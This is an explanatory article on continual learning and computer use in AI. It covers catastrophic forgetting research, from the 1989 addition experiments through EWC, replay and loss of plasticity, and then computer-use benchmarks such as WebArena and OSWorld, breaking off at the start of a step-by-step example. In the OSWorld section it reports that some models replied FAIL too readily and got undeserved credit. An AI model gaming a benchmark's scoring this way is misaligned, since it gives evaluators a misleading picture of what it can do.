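# Continual learning and computer use as possible step-changes in AI capability

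## What continual learning and computer use mean

Continual learning is an AI system's ability to keep improving from its own experience after release without losing what it could already do. Computer use is the ability to operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as an office worker does. In 2025 several researchers and commentators said that AI models lacked both abilities and could abruptly become more useful once they gained them. Their forecasts of when models will gain these abilities differ by years.

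Preparing a small business's taxes involves both abilities. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, used the example in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). An AI assistant would search the owner's email, shop orders and work chat, write to suppliers for missing invoices and collect the receipts. It would then sort business expenses from private ones, ask the owner about doubtful cases, fill in the form and send it to the tax office. Patel's standard was what a competent general manager could do in a week. Suppose the business is a bakery with one owner, four suppliers and a delivery van that the owner's family drives at weekends.

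### How a language model is trained

The bakery's assistant would run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. A neural network passes numbers through layers of connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start random. During pre-training, the network predicts the next word in an existing text, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more probable. This is repeated over an immense amount of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

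Models work on tokens, which are often fragments of words rather than whole words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its Claude models. If θ stands for all the weights and c for the text so far, the model computes a probability p(next token | c, θ), and pre-training searches for the θ that makes the training text as probable as possible. If the surrounding software stays the same, any later improvement in the model's answers has to come from a change in θ or c.

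A model that has only been pre-trained continues documents well but follows instructions poorly. Developers correct this with two methods, both of which change θ. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as several thousand completed tax returns. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people who rank the model's answers or from an automatic check. In tax work, a program can check that the expenses add up to the total on the bank statement, but only a person who understands the bakery can judge whether a tank of fuel was a business cost.

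Developers also use RL to teach specific office skills before release. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where AI models practice navigating a web browser or writing financial models in Excel.

### Why the weights stay fixed after release

Developers normally freeze a model's weights when they release it. Praise or correction from users in a chat therefore doesn't change the weights, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

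There are good reasons for this. New training tends to overwrite old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A model that updated itself on every user's feedback would also be easy to corrupt. Hostile users could train it to produce racist text, and even well-meaning users would gradually erode what it had learned before. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warns that the results of safety tests done before release may no longer hold for a model that keeps learning.

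However, "frozen" describes only one version of a model, and developers keep releasing new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers keeping large models current through continued fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts, without repeating the full pre-training. Transformer therefore overstates the work involved when it writes that an update requires retraining on everything the model already learned plus the new material.

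A new version of the model may be better at tax in general but still contain no information about this bakery. Whether the owner can change that depends on the supplier. Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights while leaving the original weights unchanged. Anthropic's glossary does not list fine-tuning among the current functions of the Claude programming interface.

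### What the context window holds

With θ fixed, only c can change. The context window is the text and images that a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* says it includes the standing instructions, every message, document and image, the results of every tool, and the model's own output. Recent Claude models accept up to 1 million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages by Anthropic's estimate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens.

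Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context window fills, so its size is not the only limit. A request to the largest models can also include at most 600 images, which matters for an assistant that takes a screenshot after each click. In a long job, the surrounding software therefore has to discard old material or replace it with a summary.

Models can improve at a task within the window without any change to their weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in-context learning in 2020. If the owner corrects the assistant's treatment of ten receipts, the assistant is more likely to handle the eleventh correctly, because the corrections are now part of c. Patel observed the same effect when he wrote essays with a model. Its first suggestions were poor. They became useful after he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model his version, but the improvement was lost when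 the session ended.

Developers work around this loss with a memory system, which keeps notes, files or a database outside the model. The assistant writes to it during one session, and the software copies the relevant parts into the context window in a later session. Claude recalls earlier chats this way.

### Three conditions for continual learning

Research on continual learning is older than language models. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning incrementally from a non-stationary stream of data, meaning data whose character shifts over time. For an assistant already in use, the definition needs to be more specific to the job, and it has three conditions.

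- **Persistent updates during deployment.** Something in the system changes as a result of its work, and the change outlasts the session. If the owner explains in March how to split the van's costs, the explanation still has an effect in April.
- **Efficient learning from those updates.** A new bookkeeper needs to hear the van rule once or twice. A system that needs 5,000 corrected examples fails this condition, because no bakery will ever produce them.
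- **No serious forgetting.** Learning the bakery's habits must leave earlier abilities intact, including the assistant's general competence in tax law and arithmetic.

A system either keeps updates or does not, whereas efficiency and forgetting are matters of degree. A failure of persistence is also different from forgetting. An assistant that starts each session from the same blank state has lost its updates. Forgetting occurs when new learning overwrites old, as when an assistant masters the van rule and then begins to miscalculate sales tax.

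Researchers disagree about whether notes and files can satisfy the first condition or whether only a change in the model's weights can. According to Transformer, a model learns when it updates its weights, and consulting a database of old chats doesn't count. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical account of language models, calls in-context learning "ephemeral and memoryless" and contrasts it with the lasting adaptation of continual learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does classify in-context learning as a learning method, though not a method of training parameters, because the model picks up an answer from the examples in its context.

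The mathematics makes the boundary less sharp than the strict view suggests. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, analysed the transformer block, the repeated unit from which most language models are built. Let W be certain weights inside the block, c the context and x the current input. They showed that

block(c, x; W) = block(x; W + ΔW),

where ΔW is a small correction that represents the context. Running the block with the context gives the same result as running it without the context on slightly altered weights. So in-context learning already behaves like a weight update, but a temporary one: remove c and the correction goes with it.

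The objection about persistence remains. A notes file partly answers it, because the file survives the session and can restore the relevant part of c, but it is unclear how much a file can preserve. Patel reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement it had worked out with him, because the automatic summary of the session had left out the reason for it. A file that records "van: 70% business" but omits the owner's reasoning will fail in the same way when the bakery buys a second van.

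It therefore seems better to judge continual learning by its result than by its mechanism. If the third year's return needs far fewer corrections than the first, and the assistant's other work has not deteriorated, the system has learned continually, whatever part of it changed. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) summary of expert interviews, also allows for different mechanisms, naming larger or better-used context windows and rapid adaptation of the weights as two possible routes to "learning on the job".

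### Computer use, and the alternatives to it

A language model by itself only produces output. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, called a harness, lets it work towards a goal over many steps. For computer use, the harness sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a click at a given position or a line of typing. The harness carries out the action, takes another screenshot, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or abandoned. Each cycle requires grounding, which means matching an intended action such as "press Submit" to the right place on the screen.

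Agents can often use the same software without a screen. A programming interface lets one program request data or an action from another in a fixed format. If the bakery's bank offers one, a single request can return the year's payments as rows of text. On a command line, the agent types commands and reads text back, for example to rename 300 receipts or add up a column of figures. Anthropic's glossary describes the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside data and tools in this way.

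Where such a connection exists, it is usually simpler than using the screen. To get the same bank data through the website, the agent has to log in, find the statements page, set the dates, close a pop-up window and press the export button, and one misplaced click can spoil the result. Patel notes that images also take more computing power to process than text. But an agent that can operate a screen can also use services that have no connection for software. The flour supplier, for example, may have only an ordering website, and the agent can still get the invoices from it.

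Many agents combine these routes, so a good result on command-line tasks is weak evidence that an agent can use a screen well. The tax job divides roughly as follows.

| Part of the job | Screen operation | Learning the owner's habits |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the year's bank payments | Only if the bank has no programming interface | No |
| Download invoices from the suppliers' websites | Yes, for sites built only for people | A little: where each site keeps its invoices |
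| Write to a supplier about a missing invoice | No, if the agent can reach the email account directly | Some: whom to contact and how |
| Split the van's costs between bakery and family | No | Yes: the owner's rule and its exceptions |
| Choose which doubtful items to raise with the owner | No | Yes: the owner's earlier answers |
| Fill in and file the return | Yes, if the tax office accepts only a web form | A little: choices made in earlier years |

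Either ability could arrive without the other. An assistant that could use a computer very well but didn't retain what it learned would ask about the van again every spring. If an assistant had learned all the owner's habits but couldn't use a website, the owner would still have to download the invoices.

Continual learning could also improve computer use. People do not practice in advance on every program they might need, as Patel points out, and an agent that learned on the job would not have to either. It might struggle with the flour supplier's website in the first month and use it easily by the third.

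### What would count as a step-change

A step-change is a gain in usefulness that is well above the prior trend and caused by a new ability. Testing for one requires a measure of what users can delegate, several years of data on it, and a reason to think the new ability caused any jump.

Progress on the tax job can be measured by the hours of human work that remain when the owner uses the best available assistant and insists on a correct return. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 hours remained in the first year, then 34, 29 and 25. The hours are falling by about 15% a year, and on that trend about 21 would remain the next year. A result of 20 would be ordinary progress, while 5 would be a break from the trend. Comparing the hours spent on each part of the job would help identify the cause of a break. If the cause was screen operation, the hours spent on supplier websites should fall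 sharply while those spent on the van's costs stay close to their old trend.

A higher benchmark score would not be enough for a step-change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse in real conditions, because the tests omit much of the complexity of real work. An agent could double its score on a set of prepared web forms and still save the bakery's owner no time if she had to check every entry.

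Slow adoption is not evidence against a step-change. AISI notes that technologies often take time to spread after they are developed, which is why the measure concerns what users can delegate rather than how many of them do so.

AI capabilities are already improving quickly, which sets a high bar for a step-change. AISI cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate the length more than triples in a year, so a doubling over twelve months would be a slowdown by this measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave a shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

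An ability can also matter enormously without producing a break. In a June 2025 essay, Patel predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they could learn continually. Writing later for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected more gradual progress, like that of in-context learning, which GPT-3 introduced in 2020 and developers have kept improving since. If continual learning arrives through a series of partial versions, the hours of work left to the bakery's owner could fall gradually from 25 to almost none. That would not be a step-change by the test above, even though she would have handed over the whole job.

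## Why neural networks forget: research from 1989 to 2024

Catastrophic forgetting came to wide attention in 1989, when the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published an experiment in which a small network learned to add. They called the forgetting "catastrophic interference".

### The addition experiment

McCloskey and Cohen wanted to know whether neural networks learn and forget as people do. Their network had 28 input units for the two digits and the operation, 50 units in the middle, and 24 output units for the answer (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989, *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*). It learned all the addition problems without difficulty when trained on them in random order.

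McCloskey and Cohen then changed the order. They first trained the network on the 17 sums that involve a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, then only on the 17 sums that involve a two. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos, and to 30% after two. According to French's *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), accuracy fell to 20% within five passes, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

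People also forget, but more slowly. In an older experiment that French describes, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, and again it forgot abruptly. Researchers already knew new learning disturbed old learning in these networks, but had assumed the effect was mild or easy to avoid.

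Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the addition experiment with 16 sums in each set. The network's correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the ones together with a new set of sums, the threes. Three passes raised accuracy on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%, and the network relearned them faster than it learned the threes. So the weights still held some trace of the old sums, even when the network got them wrong. French adds that later experiments found cases of deeper forgetting.

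Hetherington and Seidenberg also tried a more gradual schedule, which introduced new sums while the network was still practicing old ones. After 2,730 trials without any sums involving the number one, the network still got 91% of those sums right. They argued that schools teach arithmetic this way and that strict blocks of practice were unrealistic.

That point is fair for children but less reassuring for an assistant at work. A bakery doesn't schedule its year so that old problems return at suitable intervals. The tax return comes up once a year, after months of invoices and supplier emails.

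### Stability and plasticity

French attributes catastrophic forgetting to neural networks' use of one set of weights for everything they learn, which is also what makes them useful. Hetherington and Seidenberg illustrate this with a network that learned to pronounce 2,897 English words. Because the words share weights, training on TINT also affects words with similar spellings, helping with MINT but hurting PINT. When the network was trained on PINT alone for 20 trials, its error on TINT rose, but two more trials on TINT were enough to reverse the increase.

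Researchers call the general difficulty the stability–plasticity problem, because a system needs plasticity to learn new information and stability to keep what it has already learned. A table that stores every word separately is perfectly stable because adding an entry never changes the others, but it can't pronounce a word it doesn't contain. A neural network can, but this ability comes with interference between new words and old ones.

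Early remedies reduced the overlap. French's method strengthened the most active units for each example and weakened the rest, so different examples relied on different parts of the network. This reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many examples to learn. But networks with such sparse codes were worse at generalising to new examples and telling them apart.

### A network with two weights

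A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is enough to show how forgetting happens. Its output for an input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its error on an example is half the squared difference between the output and the target.

Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2. The weights (1, 1) fit it exactly, as do any other two weights that add up to 2.

Task B also has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 0. The network currently outputs 1. Because x₂ is zero, w₂ doesn't affect this output, so training leaves w₂ unchanged and lowers w₁ from 1 to 0. With weights (0, 1), the network gets task B right, but its output on task A has fallen from 2 to 1.

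The network had the capacity for both tasks, since the weights (0, 2) fit A and B exactly. To reach those weights, w₂ has to rise from 1 to 2 to offset the fall in w₁. But task B's example contains no information about w₂, and task A's example, which does, is no longer used in training.

### Elastic weight consolidation

If the old data are gone, one option is to protect the weights that mattered for it. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). While the network learns task B, the training procedure minimises

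L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*_A,ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is a weight, and θ*_A,ᵢ is its value after task A. Fᵢ is the weight's importance to task A, and λ sets how strongly the procedure protects the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

They take Fᵢ from the diagonal of a table called the Fisher information matrix. Near a solution it measures how sharply the error on task A rises when that one weight moves and all others stay where they are. In the two-weight network, the error on A rises equally fast for either weight, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. With λ = 1, the quantity to minimise is

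½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The first term pulls w₁ towards 0 and the second pulls it towards 1, so it settles at 0.5. Nothing pulls w₂ away from 1. The result is (0.5, 1), which gives 1.5 on task A and 0.5 on task B, both wrong. Raising λ only shifts the error from task A to task B. With λ = 9, the weights become (0.9, 1), which is nearly right for A and badly wrong for B.

EWC misses the solution because it measures the importance of each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the two weights, so w₁ could safely fall if w₂ rose by the same amount. The full Fisher matrix contains this information in its off-diagonal entries, and a penalty that used them would lead to (0, 2). But the full matrix has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries.

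EWC is more likely to work in large networks than in this example, because they have far more weights than any one task requires. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a solution to task B therefore probably exists close to the solution for task A. They tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of all the images in one fixed way, which kept the difficulty the same but required a different solution. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty of equal strength on every weight reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the next task properly. With EWC, the network learned a long sequence of tasks with only a modest rise in errors, whereas earlier methods had given reasonable results on two at most.

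A harder test used sets of ten Atari video games. Each game was worth at most 1 point, for human-level play, so a perfect total was 10. The agent learned several games with EWC, but without it never learned more than one, so its total stayed below 1. The agent also had other help, including a separate store of recent experience for each game and a component that recognised which game it was playing. EWC protected a game only after the agent had seen 20 million frames of it, far more exposure than a bookkeeper gets from hearing the van rule twice.

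Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the basic result on shuffled and rotated digits in a paper that shares the original's title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. EWC greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. These digit tasks are small, however, and a 2021 review, *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks*, describes EWC's wider applicability as unresolved.

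### Replay, and the comparison with the brain

Replay, also called rehearsal, mixes examples from old tasks into training on new ones. In the two-weight network, training on task B lowers w₁, which brings the output on task A below 2. The replayed example from task A then raises w₂. Training ends at (0, 2), which fits both tasks.

The drawback of replay is that someone has to keep the old data and train on it again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the amount of stored data grows in proportion to the number of tasks. People who adapt a language model often don't have its original training data. Replay is also a problem for an assistant that serves many businesses, because its supplier has to keep customers' invoices and emails.

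French describes a way round the storage problem that Anthony Robins proposed in 1995. Before the new training starts, the procedure feeds random inputs to the network and records its outputs. These input-output pairs, which Robins called pseudopatterns, then stand in for the old data. In the two-weight example, if the random input is (1, 2), the old weights (1, 1) give an output of 3. Training on this pair together with task B leads to weights of (0, 1.5), which give an output of 1.5 on task A. That is better than plain training but worse than replaying the real example, which agrees with French's assessment of the technique.

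| Training on task B | Final weights | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not started | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Plain training | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| EWC, λ = 9 | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Replay of one pseudopattern | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Replay of A's example | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

The brain may rely on something similar. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly suggested that mammals avoid catastrophic forgetting because they learn in two places. The hippocampus picks up new experiences quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then replays new memories to the neocortex, which can absorb them without losing old ones. French, and separately Bernard Ans and Stéphane Rousset, built similar pairs of neural networks. One network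 learned new material, the other stored old material, and the two exchanged pseudopatterns. Both systems forgot gradually. Language models with a memory system partly resemble this arrangement. They can record new facts quickly in notes, but saving notes to an ordinary file doesn't change the model's weights.

Animals sometimes have this problem too. French reports an experiment in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They were no faster at learning the 40-second interval the second time, as if the 8-second training had erased it. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

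Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew on different biology for EWC. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its brain cells grow and stay enlarged for months, and the mouse loses the skill if experimenters erase them. A brain could both replay experiences and protect connections, but neither mechanism is evidence that the corresponding method will work in a large artificial network.

### Added modules and low-rank adapters

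Another way to avoid overwriting is to leave the old weights unchanged and give each new task its own weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues mention earlier game-playing systems that did this by adding capacity to the network. This completely preserves performance on old tasks, but the network grows with each new one, and the system needs a way to choose which part to use.

Low-rank adapters let a network grow by adding fewer weights. Much of a language model consists of large square tables of weights. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. A developer can leave these unchanged and train two thin tables, U with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and V with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and have the model use W + UV. The two thin tables have 65,536 entries in total, about 0.4% of the number in W, but UV can represent only a limited class of changes to W. The number 8 is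 the rank, and a higher rank allows more varied changes but requires training more weights.

An adapter still interferes with other tasks while it is switched on. In the two-weight network, an adapter for task B would add (−1, 0) to the frozen weights (1, 1). The weights would then be (0, 1) and the output on task A would be 1, the same as after plain training. Switching the adapter off restores task A, so the remaining problem is choosing the right adapter, which is easier if the tasks are separate. Kirkpatrick's game-playing agent had to work out which Atari game it was playing, and telling it the right answer improved its score only modestly, but Atari games look very different from one another, which makes them easier to tell apart.

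Choosing which adapter to use is harder in the bakery because one tax return might require the van rule, the flour supplier's invoice format and the ordinary sales tax rules in the same calculation. The assistant would then need all its adapters active at once. If the developer instead trains a single adapter on each lesson in turn, later lessons can overwrite earlier ones.

### When a network stops learning

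All of these methods protect old abilities. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied the opposite failure, in which long training makes a network worse at learning anything new. This loss of plasticity shows up in tests on the latest task, rather than in the tests on old tasks that reveal catastrophic forgetting.

Their main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They paired 1,000 of its categories to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well.

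On early tasks, the network reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, it scored close to or below a linear network, which has no intermediate layers and can learn only simple distinctions. Dohare and colleagues found the same pattern across many network designs and training settings, though the settings mainly affected when the decline began.

They also ran an experiment with CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. The network started with five categories and received five more at a time. It kept training on all the old images, so it had full replay. At first it did better than a new network trained from random weights on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. So replay, which solves the two-weight problem completely, doesn't prevent this loss of accuracy.

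The effect was more severe in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard algorithm that developers have also used to train language models from human feedback. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, and the robot got worse at adapting. When the friction stayed constant, its performance still collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt.

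Many of the networks' units had gone dormant, and others had become near-copies of one another. The weights in the robot's network had also grown steadily. A new network starts with small random weights and varied units, but long training reduces this variety.

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, puts some of it back. Ordinary training continues as usual, but the procedure also keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness:

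u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of the weights from the unit to the next layer. A unit gets a low score if it is rarely active or its output hardly affects other units. From time to time, the procedure picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the next layer at first. The procedure can't replace it again for a set number of steps, which gives it time to become useful. Replacements are rare, with about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

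That was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100, where the network finished with 76.13% accuracy on all 100 categories. Continual backpropagation also did best on the ImageNet tasks, and it kept the robot improving when friction was constant.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that only methods that keep adding variety can preserve plasticity indefinitely. Their own ImageNet results slightly qualify this conclusion, because L2 regularisation, a conventional method that pulls all weights towards zero, kept the network improving over at least 5,000 tasks. It worked less well for the robot at constant friction, where the weights became too small for the robot to settle on good behaviour.

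It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. Dohare and colleagues did not test any, because a systematic study would have cost too much. In a separate test with shuffled digits, larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some. The problem may also not appear over a small number of tasks. One bakery's corrections might never be enough to cause it, but a supplier that updated a single model for years on all its customers' work would have more reason to worry.

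Keeping a network plastic doesn't ensure that it remembers what it learned earlier. The ImageNet experiment didn't retest the network on old pairs. That same year, van de Ven and colleagues wrote in a review that deep networks "almost completely lack" the human ability to learn continually.

### Early measurements in language models

By the early 2020s, researchers had some reason to hope that large pre-trained models would forget less. The idea was old. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a workshop summary, describes Hetherington's proposal to train a network in advance on a large body of similar material. French reports that this eliminated interference when the material had a regular structure. New examples then resemble what the network already handles, so learning them requires only small changes to its weights.

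Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found the same advantage in modern networks, where large pre-trained models were much more resistant to forgetting than models that started from random weights. Dyer and Lewkowycz's summary for Google Research, *Effect of scale on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2022), reported that resistance rose steadily with the size of the model and its pre-training data. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) also suggests that size helps, in this case through more units per layer.

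Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, got what looks like the opposite result. They fine-tuned language models on five writing tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining and writing headlines. After each task they tested the model's general abilities, which the fine-tuning was not meant to change. They measured forgetting as the fall in a test score relative to its starting value, averaged over the five rounds of testing. These were the results for BLOOMZ, a family of models in several sizes:

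| Size (billion weights) | Domain knowledge, start and end | Forgetting | Reading comprehension, start and end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 27.19 → 23.84 | 9.54% | 36.77 → 27.28 | 18.04% |
| 1.7 | 28.72 → 24.52 | 10.72% | 42.65 → 30.09 | 24.29% |
| 3 | 30.04 → 24.29 | 14.63% | 48.29 → 31.38 | 27.56% |
| 7.1 | 33.08 → 25.61 | 18.37% | 48.79 → 33.05 | 26.75% |

On domain knowledge, forgetting nearly doubled between the smallest model and the largest. But most of these questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model started barely above that, so its score could not drop much. All four models ended close to the level of guessing, and the largest lost more because it started higher. On reading comprehension, the largest model forgot slightly less than the one with 3 billion weights and still had the best final score of the four. The experiment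 is therefore good evidence that these models forget, but not that size makes forgetting worse.

The study also tested only one order of tasks and no model with more than 7.1 billion weights. Luo and colleagues suggest that models with 70 billion or more weights might need smaller changes to learn a new task.

A mild form of replay reduced forgetting in LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 general instructions into its fine-tuning data. Without them, fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a humanities test from 34.72% to 26.8%. With them, the score fell only to 30%, a loss about two-fifths smaller.

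The models in these experiments are now several generations old. Since late 2024, researchers have tried new ways to limit forgetting. Titans and Nested Learning are designs in which some weights change during use, while in self-distillation a model learns partly from its own outputs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026), a preprint that compares twenty recent models, reports that fine-tuning on new tasks still often damages earlier abilities, despite the models' larger size and newer training. The preprint also proposes a remedy that restricts how the weights can change. Its inventors claim that, at best, it prevents 94.2% of the loss in models with public weights.

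## How software agents came to operate a screen, 2017 to 2024

Neural networks were using web pages years before language models could attempt it. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) presented a platform on which agents completed tasks on the internet with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Researchers then moved from toy web pages to working websites, and later to whole computers. In October 2024 Anthropic released a language model that could operate an ordinary desktop.

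### Toy web pages

The 2017 agent was a convolutional network, a type of model designed for images. According to *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023), it took a picture of the page and the page's underlying structure as input, and returned a click at a given position or a key press.

World of Bits grew into MiniWoB++, a set of 125 very simple web pages. On one, the agent has to book a flight by filling in a form. A program built into each page scores the outcome. As *OpenHands* (2024) points out, these tasks need few steps and never lead to a second page.

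Even so, they were hard to learn. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* quotes the 2017 paper's conclusion that standard training gave adequate results but left a large gap between agents and humans. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) described one reason in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration*. An agent learns by trial and error only if some of its trials succeed, and a single mistake on a booking form can ruin the whole sequence.

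Many early agents also bypassed the screen by picking buttons directly from the browser's internal list of page elements, including buttons that were not visible. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) restricted its agents to a mouse and keyboard, partly in the hope that the skill would carry over to programs without such a list.

### Working websites

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena*, a set of working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store. They filled the copies with data from real sites and ran them on their own machines, so the pages stayed the same between tests and no site could block the agent as a bot.

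The 812 tasks include finding out when the user last bought shampoo and deleting a scammer's reviews. In one of the longer tasks, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plans a route between them on a map and writes the route into a project file.

Earlier tests had often compared the agent's actions with a recorded sequence, which penalised any other valid route. Zhou and colleagues instead scored the outcome. They compared answers with a reference answer, using GPT-4 as the judge where wording could vary, and checked changes to a site with a program that inspected the page or the site's database. The best agent, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%.

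The harness also made a large difference. *WebOperator* (2025) lists two later agents that both used GPT-4o but scored 19.2% and 37.2% on WebArena.

WebArena numbers the elements on each page, so an agent can press "Add to Cart" by writing "click [1582]", without having to work out where the button is on the screen. Zhou and colleagues suspected that agents failed for other reasons, such as not exploring the site or not recovering from errors.

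### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on whole computers. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the researchers can reset to a saved state. The agent controls it with commands such as click(300, 540), which cover everything a mouse and keyboard can do. The agent can also reply WAIT, DONE or FAIL.

The benchmark has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a free operating system, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. Of the tasks, 268 use a single program and 101 combine several. Most come from forums, tutorials and the researchers' own ideas, and 84 come from earlier benchmarks. Many begin partway through a job, with files already open. Thirty tasks are impossible, for example because the program lacks the required feature, and the agent should reply FAIL.

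A script checks the state of the computer at the end of each task. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's stored cookies. If it was to fill in a table, the script opens the spreadsheet file. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions. Building the benchmark took nine computer science students about 1,800 hours, or nearly five hours per task.

The human baseline came from computer science students who had not seen the tasks or used the software before, so it reflects capable newcomers rather than experienced users of each program. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, but only 49.57% of the tasks that took people more than three minutes.

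GPT-4, the best model, completed 12.24% of the 369 tasks within the limit of 15 steps. It read the accessibility tree, a text description of the windows, buttons and labels, and did not see the screen. The best model working from screenshots alone completed 5.80%. An agent that replied FAIL to every task would have scored 8.1%, because that is the correct answer to the 30 impossible tasks. Small differences between such low scores therefore mean little, and Xie and colleagues observed some models giving up too readily and getting undeserved credit.

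Agents sometimes succeeded without using the screen. One agent was told to cut a clip from a video with GIMP but used a command-line tool instead. Agents generally did better where they could type commands than in office programs. No model completed more than 8% of the tasks that combined several programs, while people completed 73.27%.

Automatic checking also makes mistakes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 more recent OSWorld runs that the scripts had marked as failures. The agent had found a valid solution in eight of them, and two more involved broken tasks, including one to display the battery level on a virtual machine with no battery. The audit covered only runs marked as failures, so it can't show how often the scripts passed bad work.

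Agents scored low on Windows as well as Ubuntu. *Windows Agent Arena* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) adapted OSWorld's framework to more than 150 Windows tasks. Its agent completed 19.5% of them, compared with 74.5% for an unassisted person.

### One cycle, step by step

Suppose the bakery's assistant needs an invoice from the flour supplier's website, and the page has an "Invoices" button near the top right corner.

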